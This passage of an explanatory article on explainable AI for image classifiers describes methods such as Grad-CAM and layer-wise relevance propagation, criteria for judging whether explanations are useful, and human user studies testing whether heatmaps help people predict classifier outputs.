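# Explainable AI for image classifiers: what counts as an explanation a human can use

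## Image classifiers, kinds of explanation and the tests of usefulness

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain a model's workings or outputs in terms a person can understand. In computer vision, the model is often an image classifier, which takes an image and returns a label, usually with a confidence score. Since about 2011, researchers have proposed many methods for explaining why a given photograph got its label. Most of these methods produce another picture, such as a copy of the photograph with the important regions coloured in. These pictures are easy to make, but testing whether they help anyone is harder because it requires experiments with people.

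Much software needs no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of postal code sorting and argue that people can simply use a system when its errors do little harm or long study has shown that it works. They argue that explanation becomes necessary when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete, for instance because nobody can list in advance all the situations in which the system might fail. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give a small example. They trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It did well on further pictures from the search engine but worse, at 82% accuracy, on other images. Heatmaps, which mark the image regions that a method rates as important for the output, highlighted faces and hairstyles.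 In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy rose to 90%. However, the method's inventors read the heatmaps themselves, and no second group looked for the fault without heatmaps.

### How a classifier turns pixels into scores

A colour image reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The basic unit of computation is the neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a non-linear function (Fel, 2025, *Sparks of Explainability*). A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

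Most user studies in this field concern convolutional networks. These networks apply a small block of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. This produces a grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the local pattern matches the filter. Filters in the first layer typically respond to edges and patches of colour. Later filters take the earlier feature maps as input, so they respond to combinations of these patterns, such as textures and then parts of objects. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps, so each later value summarises a larger area of the image. The final layers convert the last feature maps into one score per class, and the softmax function rescales these class scores into positive values that add up to one. The class with the highest value becomes the label, and that value is the confidence score. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in many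 of the experiments, has 1,000 classes in its standard version.

Vision transformers, a newer design, cut the image into patches and use an operation called attention to combine information from all of them at once, so the top left corner can interact directly with the bottom right. They also output a list of class scores.

A training program sets the network's weights automatically. It repeatedly runs small batches of labelled images through the network, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. This procedure doesn't specify which features of the image should lead to the right label. If wolves in the training photographs usually stand in snow, the network can learn to rely on the snow instead of the wolf. A feature that goes with a label in the training data but has no real connection to it is called a spurious signal.

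An engineer can print out every weight of a trained classifier, but a person can't follow the computation from that list. Fel counts 25 million weights and other learned parameters in ResNet-50, a convolutional network that many user studies use, and 632 million in the large vision transformer ViT-H. In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) estimate that a ResNet carries out about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify a single image. A person who checked one operation per second would need more than three hundred years. Reading only a few weights doesn't solve the problem, because the effect of each one depends on what the later layers do with the result. Gilpin and colleagues distinguish completeness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the system's operation, from interpretability, which requires a description simple enough for a person to follow.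 The full list of weights is complete but nearly useless because it is too long and complex to follow. Every practical method leaves out most of the computation, and the methods differ in what they keep.

### The main kinds of explanation

Heatmaps (also called saliency maps or attribution maps) assign each region of an image a number for its importance to one particular output. Some methods calculate how sensitive the class score is to each pixel. Others cover parts of the image and record how the score changes, or use the feature maps inside the network.

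A second approach shows the user training images that the classifier represents in a similar way to the new one. Influence functions, a more elaborate version, estimate how the model would have turned out if a particular training image had counted for slightly more or less. For prototype explanations, the designer builds a classifier that scores a class by comparing regions of the new image with stored patches of training images. The user sees the matching pairs, such as the beaks of two birds. These explanations come from the classifier's own architecture, whereas most heatmap methods work on an already trained classifier.

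Concept-based explanations use visual properties, such as stripes, instead of pixels. Fel describes a well-known procedure in which a researcher collects images with stripes and a set of random images, feeds both through the network, and fits a straight boundary between the two sets of internal activations. The direction perpendicular to that boundary represents "striped", and the researcher can then measure how much the network's score for "zebra" depends on it. Other methods extract recurring directions from the network automatically, but people have to work out what they mean. Feature visualization is a related approach. A program adjusts an artificial image until it activates a chosen neuron or concept direction as strongly as possible, with a penalty to keep the image from turning into noise. The result shows what one part of the network responds to and isn't tied to any particular photograph.

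A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the image that the classifier would label differently. Typically, an image-generating model edits the image step by step until the label changes, and the user compares the two versions.

### Grad-CAM, step by step

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is one of the most widely used heatmap methods. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps respond to fairly meaningful things, such as object parts, and still record where those things are in the image. Later layers lose this location information.

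First the program runs the image through the network, and the user picks a class $c$, say "tiger cat". Let $y^c$ be the score for that class before softmax, and let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$. The program then works backwards through the network to find the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to each of these values, that is, how much the cat score would rise if the value rose a little. Averaging the gradients over all $Z$ positions in a feature map gives a single weight for the whole map:

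$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Finally the program adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose there are only two feature maps. One responds to stripes and has weight 0.5 for "tiger cat"; the other responds to grass and has weight −0.2. Where the stripe map has the value 4 and the grass map has the value 1, the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, and the heatmap is bright. Where there are no stripes and the grass value is 3, the total is −0.6, which ReLU turns into zero. Selvaraju and colleagues apply ReLU to keep only the evidence in favour of the class. Without it, the heatmaps sometimes highlighted other objects as well.

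Grad-CAM's inventors used networks with feature maps of 14 by 14 positions, so the heatmap is a coarse grid that the program stretches over the photograph. A highlighted patch on the cat's flank doesn't show whether stripes, fur or outline raised the score, and the inventors concede that such a map doesn't make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. To add detail, they multiply the map by a finer, pixel-level one and call the combination Guided Grad-CAM. The weights are also approximations, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and removing the cat altogether is a large one. But the method needs little computation, only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and no retraining.

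### Three criteria of usefulness

A classifier $f$ takes an image $x$ and returns a label $f(x)$, and $E$ denotes an explanation of that label. A user studies some images with their labels and explanations, and then makes a guess $u$. The researcher's choice among three criteria determines what the user guesses and what counts as a correct guess.

Under the **predictive criterion**, the user sees a new image $x'$ and guesses what the classifier will output. The guess is right if $u(x') = f(x')$. Whether the classifier itself is right does not come into it: if it calls a husky a wolf, the correct guess is "wolf". Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, turn this into a score by comparing users who studied explanations with users who studied the same images and labels without them:

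$$\text{Utility} = \frac{P\big(u_E(x') = f(x')\big)}{P\big(u_0(x') = f(x')\big)}$$

Here $u_E$ is the guess of a user who had explanations and $u_0$ is the guess of a user who had none. If users with explanations predict 75% of the outputs correctly and users without them predict 60%, the utility is 1.25. A value of 1 means that the explanations did not improve the users' predictions.

The **causal criterion** is met when the user knows how the output changes when somebody intervenes on the image. Let $T$ be an intervention, such as replacing the snow with grass. A user who has seen $x$, $f(x)$ and $E$ predicts what the classifier will return for the altered image, and is right if $u(T(x)) = f(T(x))$. Alternatively, the user can propose a change that would produce a desired label. Meeting this criterion takes more than predicting outputs for new photographs. In the doctor and nurse example,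 a user could predict most outputs from whether the person was a woman and still not know whether a different haircut would change the label, because face and hair occur together in ordinary photographs and only an intervention separates them.

The **decision criterion** concerns the user's own job. Let $y$ be the true answer and $d$ the user's decision. The explanation is useful if

$$P\big(d_E(x) = y\big) > P\big(d_0(x) = y\big)$$

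where the user behind $d_0$ sees the classifier's label but no explanation. The target is now the truth, and the classifier's output is only advice. For a doctor with an X-ray this means appropriate reliance: accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Knowledge of the classifier's rule does not guarantee this, because the doctor must also be able to tell when the rule fails.

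Simulatability, a term used throughout the literature, means how well a person can predict a model's output. It covers the predictive and causal criteria but not the decision criterion. Forward simulation tests the predictive criterion by having a person predict the output for a given image. Counterfactual simulation tests the causal criterion by having the person predict how the output changes when the image does. Doshi-Velez and Kim introduced both tests in 2017, but their counterfactual version asked people what they would have to change to get a different output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had people predict the result of a ready-made edit instead, because creative suggestions are hard to collect in bulk. Recent work on language models has kept this form, as the definitions in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) show.

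The causal criterion has a background in philosophical theories of manipulability, which hold that a cause is something one can change in order to change the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and manipulability* (2008) surveys these theories, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl is among those who have developed the idea in terms of interventions. Image classifiers suit it unusually well because anyone with access to one can edit a photograph and run the classifier again, whereas nobody can rerun an economy with one thing different. It is hard to change only one thing in a photograph, however, because covering the snow with a grey box also adds a grey box to the image.

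Support for the predictive criterion comes from psychology. *The structure and function of explanations* (Lombrozo, 2006) reviews evidence that explanations help people apply what they know to new cases. In an experiment by Bob Rehder, participants learned that a member of an invented category, such as the "Kehoe ant", had a certain property, and judged whether another member would have it too. Without an explanation, they went by overall resemblance. When they read that a particular feature caused the property, they looked for that feature and almost ignored resemblance. Ideally, a heatmap would do the same for someone trying to predict a classifier's output, but it doesn't name a cause, as the explanations in Rehder's experiment did. Much of the other evidence concerns people who produce explanations themselves. *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning*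 (Brockbank and Walker, 2022) finds that doing so helps people generate hypotheses but not evaluate them. Lombrozo also notes that explanations based on false beliefs can perpetuate errors.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness and plausibility compete with usefulness as standards for explanations, and papers often conflate the two. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output, whether or not a person understands it. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating them and warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to assess whether a defendant will reoffend.

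People cannot reliably judge whether an explanation is faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use mechanical tests. A common one erases the pixels that a heatmap ranks highest and measures how far the class score falls. In a related check, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images and compared the resulting changes in score with the Grad-CAM maps. The rank correlation (1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.254, which is weak but higher than the 0.168 of Guided Backpropagation, an older pixel-level method. Colin and colleagues note that the result of an erasure test depends on what fills the erased area, and that a heatmap method that uses the same filling internally gets an unfair advantage. Testing faithfulness is also an open problem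 for language models, where different tests can lead to different conclusions, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

How attractive a heatmap looks is also a poor guide to how useful it is. Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs containing two kinds of object, made a heatmap for one of them, and asked 43 online workers which object it depicted. The workers were right 44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation and 53% with Deconvolution, even though the researchers found Deconvolution's images less attractive. With Guided Grad-CAM, they were right 61% of the time.

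An explanation can meet the decision criterion without being faithful at all. Jacovi and Goldberg give an example concerning text, in which a system highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

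Simulatability is more closely connected to faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) follows a line of work that treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, where a person or a language model has to derive the output from the explanation. This seems partly right. If explanations enable people to predict a classifier's outputs on new images, they must have conveyed something true about its behaviour. But poor predictions don't show that an explanation is inaccurate, because it may just be too complicated for the people using it.

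### Evaluation with and without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted tests into three groups by how close they come to real use, and later authors have largely kept their terms. *Application-grounded* evaluation has real users do the real task, such as radiologists diagnosing patients with and without explanations. For this setting, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a demanding comparison with explanations written by another human. *Human-grounded* evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task, so that members of the public can take part at modest cost. It includes forward and counterfactual simulation, as well as asking people which of two explanations they think is better, although that question measures plausibility. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and scores explanations by a formula, such as the fall in class score after erasing pixels.

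Tests that score explanations with a formula, without human subjects, are the easiest to run but provide the least evidence about users. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend them mainly when experiments with people have already shown that the formula tracks something people need, when a method is still immature, or when testing on people would be unethical. They also ask that the evaluation match the claim. A heatmap's high score on pixel erasure supports only a claim about pixel erasure, so someone who says that the heatmap helps doctors should test it on doctors.

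### The parts of a user study

Poor task design can ruin a study with participants. If participants can see the explanation while they predict the label, it may give away the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore used separate items for explaining and for testing. Colin and colleagues removed explanations from the test phase, so participants had to rely on what they had learned. Prior knowledge can also inflate scores. Someone who ignores the explanations and just names the animal correctly will predict 95% of the outputs of a classifier that is right 95% of the time. Both teams prevented this by balancing their test items between correct and incorrect outputs. Hase and Bansal also required an answer to every item, because otherwise a method that covers only a few cases could look excellent on those few. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), on language models, instead allows "cannot tell"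 as an answer and measures separately how many cases an explanation covers and how often the resulting guesses are right.

The test also needs a baseline group that does the same task without the explanation being tested. For simulation, this group should see the same example images and outputs, since people learn a good deal about a classifier from examples alone. For decisions, it should see the classifier's label, so that any benefit from the label isn't attributed to the explanation. A control explanation is also useful because any picture may make participants pay more attention, whatever it shows. Colin and colleagues gave one group heatmaps computed from the image alone, without using the classifier. A real method should produce better results than both these heatmaps and no explanation.

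Researchers must also decide whether each participant works both with and without explanations. A within-participant design does this, which cancels out differences in ability and needs fewer people. Hase and Bansal used one to test 32 students on text and tables of data. The students predicted outputs, saw explanations, and predicted again. Colin and colleagues objected that everyone went through the phases in the same order, so some of the improvement might come from practice. They used a between-participant design, which assigns each person to a single condition and requires many more people (about 30 for each of eight conditions, in each of three experiments). Mixed designs, which combine the two approaches, are common now. The experiment in *CoAX* (2026), again on tables of data, gave each of 335 participants one type of explanation and tested them with and without it in random order.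 Another 165 people had failed a comprehension check, so the results describe the two thirds who understood the instructions.

Small studies can miss real effects. Hase and Bansal collected between 179 and 320 responses for each explanation method on each kind of data, and their 95% confidence intervals still extended about 9 to 13 percentage points on either side of the estimate. With intervals that wide, they usually could not have distinguished an explanation that raised accuracy by five points from one that had no effect.

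The last choice is the outcome measure. For simulation, it is usually the share of the participant's answers that match the model's outputs, as in *Rules or Weights?* (2026). For decisions, it is the share that match the truth, ideally with separate figures for cases the classifier got right and cases it got wrong. Many studies also ask participants how well they understood the model or how far they trusted it. Guidelines reviewed in *WebXAII* (2025) recommend collecting both kinds of measure and checking whether they agree, which is sensible because ratings and performance can diverge. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies whose results often conflicted on trust, understanding and task performance. The survey attributes these conflicts mainly to differences in how the studies measured those outcomes.

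## Predicting a classifier's output with heatmaps, in a test with 64 participants

By 2020 researchers had published many ways to make heatmaps for convolutional networks but had rarely checked whether people who see heatmaps can predict what a network will do. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 64 people. Half saw heatmaps next to photographs the network had already labelled, and the other half saw the same photographs without heatmaps. Everyone then predicted the network's output for new photographs.

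### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced. Whereas Grad-CAM relies on gradients, LRP divides up the class score itself. The program starts with the score at the output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share called its relevance. The shares in each layer must add up to the same total:

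$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class score, $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, and the last sum runs over the pixels. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it.

Bach and colleagues point out that many divisions satisfy this condition, including senseless ones, so the method also needs a rule for splitting each neuron's relevance among its inputs. The simplest rule splits it in proportion to what each input contributed. If $z_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ times the weight of its connection to neuron $j$, then

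$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 receives +6 from an input that responds to ears, +2 from one that responds to whiskers and −7 from one that responds to grass. The contributions add up to 1, so the three inputs get relevances of 6, 2 and −7. These are large numbers to come from a relevance of 1, and they grow without limit as the sum in the denominator approaches zero. Bach and colleagues therefore offer a second rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. In the sign convention of later papers, it is

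$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

Alqaraawi and colleagues set α to 2 and β to 1. The ear input now gets 2 × 6/8 = 1.5, the whisker input gets 2 × 2/8 = 0.5 and the grass input gets −1, so the total is again 1. They chose LRP after pilot studies in which most participants preferred it to LIME, a method that highlights whole patches, because LRP traces the contours of objects.

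### The task and the groups

The network was VGG16, a convolutional design from 2014. The researchers adapted it to PASCAL VOC, a collection of photos with 20 classes in which a photo can show several objects. For each class, the network gives a score between 0 and 1, and it reports the object if the score passes a threshold. The researchers didn't train the network to the highest possible accuracy, because they wanted to see whether explanations would reveal its weaknesses.

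Each participant worked through 14 new photographs, seven for the class "cat" and seven for "horse". Above each one, the screen showed 12 training images that the network represented similarly. The network had correctly reported the animal in six of these images, missed it in three (false negatives), and reported an animal that wasn't there in three (false positives). Participants wrote down which features they thought the network was sensitive to, predicted whether it would report the animal in the new photograph, and rated their confidence. They received £8 plus 50 pence for each correct prediction.

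The researchers divided participants into four groups, varying whether they saw heatmaps and whether they saw a bar chart of the network's ten highest class scores for each example. The heatmaps accompanied only the 12 examples, not the photograph for which participants had to predict the network's output.

### What participants could predict

Participants correctly predicted 60.7% of the outputs with heatmaps, compared with 55.1% without them (p = 0.045). That is a Utility score of about 1.10, or 8.5 photographs out of 14 instead of 7.7. The bar charts had no significant effect, and neither heatmaps nor bar charts changed how confident participants were. The evidence that heatmaps help is weak because the p-value is just under the usual limit of 0.05, and the gain of less than one photograph is good evidence that any benefit was small.

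Across all groups, participants predicted 79.4% of the network's correct detections, but only 46.9% of its false positives and 36.7% of its false negatives. In their conclusion, Alqaraawi and colleagues give 49.2% for false positives and 43.8% for false negatives, apparently for the heatmap groups alone. If so, and if the groups were equal in size, people without heatmaps predicted about 45% and 30%, and nearly all of the heatmaps' benefit was in predicting the network's mistakes. The researchers warn against firm conclusions about types of outcome, because they hadn't fully balanced the order of the tasks.

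Participants also overrated the network, expecting it to be right in 67.3% of cases when it was right on only six of the 14 photographs (42.9%). The selection included no true negatives, which are photographs without the animal in which the network correctly reported nothing. The network therefore reported an animal in ten of the 14, and a person who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%, well above the heatmap groups. Participants could not have known this, but it makes the difference between the groups more informative than either group's accuracy.

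The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people wrote. The researchers sorted the features that participants named into those a heatmap could highlight, such as ears, legs, fur or a saddle, and general properties, such as background, colour or image quality. The first group made up 83.9% of mentions when participants saw heatmaps and 54.6% when they did not. For horses, people who saw heatmaps named legs, outline, tail and belly more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that heatmaps helped people learn about specific features the network is sensitive to. Their data show only that people noticed what the heatmaps highlighted, because nobody checked separately whether the network relied on horses' legs.

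### Poor heatmaps or a limit of heatmaps in general

The heatmaps themselves may be unreliable. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) examined LRP on VGG-16, including the setting with α = 2 and β = 1. They replaced the relevance values at a late layer with random numbers and propagated these back towards the image. Different random numbers produced almost the same pattern of relevance. The last layers, which determine whether the answer is "cat" or "dog", therefore had very little influence on the heatmap, and maps for different classes were nearly identical. If this also held for the adapted network, participants may have been looking at outlines of animals that gave little information about the score for "cat".

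Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) interpret this behaviour more favourably in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They prove that rules of this family approximately reproduce the input image in a simple network with random weights, and argue that the maps represent the input information used in the decision, not a score for each pixel. But a user who wants to know why the network missed one cat and found another needs something closer to a score.

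Vision transformers, a newer architecture, have a related problem. Their attention mixes information from the whole image, so the evidence an explanation assigns to a bird's wing may come from elsewhere. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, painted over individual parts with the image's mean colour and found that existing part-based classifiers still assigned those parts 75–95% of their original evidence.

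A researcher can test whether the heatmaps or the people are at fault by fixing the quality of the heatmaps in advance. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes such a design, using time-series plots instead of photographs. Four groups each see heatmaps that overlap by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the region that distinguishes the classes, and then predict the AI's label.

Alqaraawi and colleagues blame a more general limit. They think explanations of single images cannot by themselves give people a solid understanding of how a network classifies. A heatmap that highlights a horse's legs shows that legs mattered in one photograph. To predict the score for a horse whose legs are hidden behind a fence, the user needs to know whether the score would fall by 0.1 or by 0.6 without them, and whether a visible tail would make up for the loss. The heatmap shows neither. It also can't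 mark contrast or lighting, which have no particular location, and it may draw attention away from them. When the network misses an animal, the map is often almost blank because there is little evidence to highlight, so the user can't see what was lacking. The researchers recommend adding information that holds across many images, such as how sensitive the "cat" score is to noses in general.

These arguments are convincing against heatmaps but weaker against single-image explanations as a whole, because a counterfactual explanation also concerns one image and does show a change large enough to alter the label. No group in the experiment received a general explanation, so we can't tell from the results whether one would have helped more.

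### Isolating the effect of an explanation

The experiment was a forward simulation, in which participants predicted the classifier's output for a new input without seeing the explanation for that input. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed showing that explanation too, but Hase and Bansal note that this often makes the task trivial. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input, and its explanation includes a predicted probability that the user can read off. Hase and Bansal also found three earlier studies that had used the same items for explaining and for testing.

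In their own forward test, on film reviews and census records, students studied the same 16 examples before both rounds of predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The examples without explanations served as the baseline. Hiding explanations means that people have to remember what they learned, which some students found hard. Alqaraawi and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the examples on the screen.

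In a counterfactual simulation, participants can still see the explanation while they answer, because it explains the original input and the question is about an edited one. Hase and Bansal chose the edits so that half changed the output, which means always answering "no change" would score 50%.

The test compared five kinds of explanation and found two clear gains. LIME raised participants' accuracy on the census records by 11.3 percentage points (p = 0.014), and prototype explanations raised it by 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation (p = 0.032). A combination of four methods did not clearly help, although users rated it among the best. With 20 comparisons in the two main tables of results, about one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, so even these gains need to be replicated.

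In one example of this difficulty, the model had rated a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive. A method called Anchor, which gives a condition under which the output will probably stay the same, gave the presence of the word "bittersweet" as that condition. The edited review had "teary" instead, so the condition no longer held and the explanation did not help predict the new output, which was negative.

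### A heatmap that gives away the label

Hiding the explanation also protects against leakage, which occurs when an explanation passes on the label without giving any reason for it. Suppose a classifier labels photographs "cat" or "dog", with equal numbers of each. A sham method waits for the label and then paints a red spot in the top left corner for "cat" and in the bottom right corner for "dog". The heatmap is $E = g(f(x))$, where $g$ assigns a different picture to each label. After a few examples, the user can reverse the code:

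$$u(x) = g^{-1}(E) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

The user scores 100% without learning anything about ears, snouts or backgrounds. If the researcher hides the spot for the new photograph, a user with no other information drops to 50%. The sham also fails a counterfactual test. The spot reveals the original photograph's label, so if half of the edits change the label, a user who relies on the spot is right about the edited version only half the time.

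Something very similar has happened with L2X, a published method that trains one network to select the important pixels of an image and a second to name the class from those pixels alone. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, let L2X select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and the second network named the digit with 96% accuracy. One pixel can't show whether a digit is a 3 or an 8. The first network had recognised the digit and passed on the answer through its choice of pixel, much as the red spot did. Jethani and colleagues propose checking such selections with a separate model trained on random subsets of pixels, so that it never learns to infer the class from which pixels were chosen. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, later derived the conditions that rule out this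 kind of leakage, showed that existing methods of this type don't meet them, and built one that does.

An explanation that leaks the answer can still be useful, since a good reason often suggests its conclusion. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) reports that a language model could guess the answer from human-written explanations alone about 85% of the time on one text collection and 97% on another. The paper therefore sorts the cases by whether the explanation alone gives away the output, measures the benefit of the explanations in each group, and averages the two figures.

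Replacing the class names with neutral labels, another possible safeguard, can give high scores to sham explanations. In text experiments with simulated users, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that an "explanation" that merely named the predicted class beat all the real concept-based methods when neutral labels were used (*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*). They recommend including such a sham as a comparison whenever class names are hidden.

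### Knowing the model and knowing the answer

In the cat and horse experiment, a participant who answered only according to whether the animal was in the picture would have scored 42.9%, so recognising the animal was no advantage. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, participants predicted whether an image classifier would label a picture correctly and also gave their own label. Seeing the pictures that the classifier represented most similarly improved their predictions of the classifier, but in some cases it made their own labels significantly less accurate, particularly when those pictures included some from the wrong class. An explanation can therefore meet the predictive criterion and still do harm under the decision criterion.

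### Showing several sufficient regions

If one heatmap contains too little information, a designer can show how the classifier responds to several combinations of regions. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each image into 49 patches and searched for the smallest sets that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence when everything else was blacked out. For 80% of the ImageNet validation images, ten patches or fewer were enough. Many images had more than one such set, and a single heatmap blends these alternatives. For example, either the head or the wing of a goldfinch might be enough on its own.

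Their structured attention graph starts from three such sets that overlap as little as possible. Below each set, it shows the patches that remain after one is removed, with the new confidence score, and it repeats this until the confidence falls below 40%. The user can see which patches the network needs.

The researchers tested the graphs on 60 engineering students in three groups. Each student answered ten questions, first without an explanation and then with one. For each question, students saw a labeled photograph and two copies of it with different parts covered, and predicted which copy would get the higher score for that label. They got an average of 8.6 out of 10 right with the graphs, 5.4 with heatmaps from the I-GOS method, and 5.3 with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Guessing would give 5. The differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Students took longer with the graphs.

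This effect is far larger than the one for cats and horses, but the test suited the graph because it asked about scores for partly covered images, which the graph displays. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that shared patches with it. The graph did not include the two versions in the question, so students still had to reason from one covering to another. With a further 40 students, the students' scores fell significantly when the researchers removed either the clicking or the graph structure, but the graph without clicking still beat both heatmap methods. The result is good evidence that people can use this information about the photograph in front of them, but it doesn't show that they could predict the classifier's label for the next photograph.

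### Choosing examples to suit the user

Alqaraawi and colleagues had also complained of little research on which examples people should see. Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *I-CEE*, kept ordinary Grad-CAM heatmaps and worked on choosing the examples. Their program extracts concepts from the classifier. The user then labels some images, and the program estimates a weight for how well the user applies each concept. A user who relies on colour and ignores shape would get high weights for colour concepts and low ones for shape. The program uses these weights to simulate the user and picks training images for which the simulated user has little confidence in the classifier's label. The idea comes from research on learning that finds people learn most from correcting errors they were confident about.

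The researchers recruited 100 people online and split them into two groups of 50. One group studied 20 explained examples chosen by I-CEE, and the other studied 20 chosen by Bayesian Teaching, an earlier method that uses the same model of the learner for everyone. Both groups then predicted the classifier's label for 15 new images. On traffic signs, accuracy was 11.5% higher with I-CEE (p = 0.007). On bird species, the groups did not differ significantly overall. On the six bird images that the classifier got wrong, the I-CEE group correctly predicted 46.3% of the labels and the other group 40.3%, a gap of less than half an image per person.

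Every group received explanations, so the experiment compares two ways of choosing examples but can't show how much either one helped. It also didn't really test personal tailoring, because the researchers designed the examples for one invented user who could tell apart only two of the four classes. They had participants study two classes first so that they would think like that user. The gain on traffic signs suggests that the choice of examples matters, at least for some tasks, but a test of tailoring would have to estimate each participant's own weights and use them to choose the examples.

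## Learning a classifier's rules from wolves, leaves and foxes

In the cat and horse experiment, nobody knew which rule the network followed, so the researchers couldn't check whether participants had found it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had avoided this problem in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, by building a classifier with a known fault, which was that it told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

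### Snow behind the wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran the photographs through a pretrained Inception network and fitted a linear classifier to the features from one of its early layers. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

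The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's labels. The classifier had labeled eight correctly, but it had labeled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

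After the students saw explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25. These are large changes, but every student answered first without explanations and then with them, so a second look at the same two mistakes may have caused some of the change. No comparison group looked twice without explanations.

Trust is also a weak measure of understanding. The experiment's only classifier was a bad one, so distrusting it was always right, and an explanation that made people suspicious of every classifier would have scored perfectly. Before the explanations, 17 students already distrusted the classifier but only 12 had mentioned snow, so at least five distrusted it for some other reason. Mentioning snow is better evidence, but a student could list it among several guesses, as all 12 did before seeing the explanations. A prediction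 requires more commitment because the participant has to say which label the classifier will give to a husky in snow, and the answer can be checked against the classifier's output.

### Three classifiers and a test of prediction

Colin and colleagues (2022) built their experiments around such predictions. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and ran three scenarios.

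For the wolves and huskies, the researchers used InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014, and biased it with photographs similar to those in the LIME experiment. Participants had to find out that the background decided the label. For the leaves, a classifier distinguished two plant families, Betulaceae and Celastraceae. People can't separate these families by the leaf's overall shape, so the researchers chose them to make participants notice finer features such as veins and margins. For the foxes, the researchers used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, two ImageNet classes that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet often confuses. The aim was to understand the network's mistakes.

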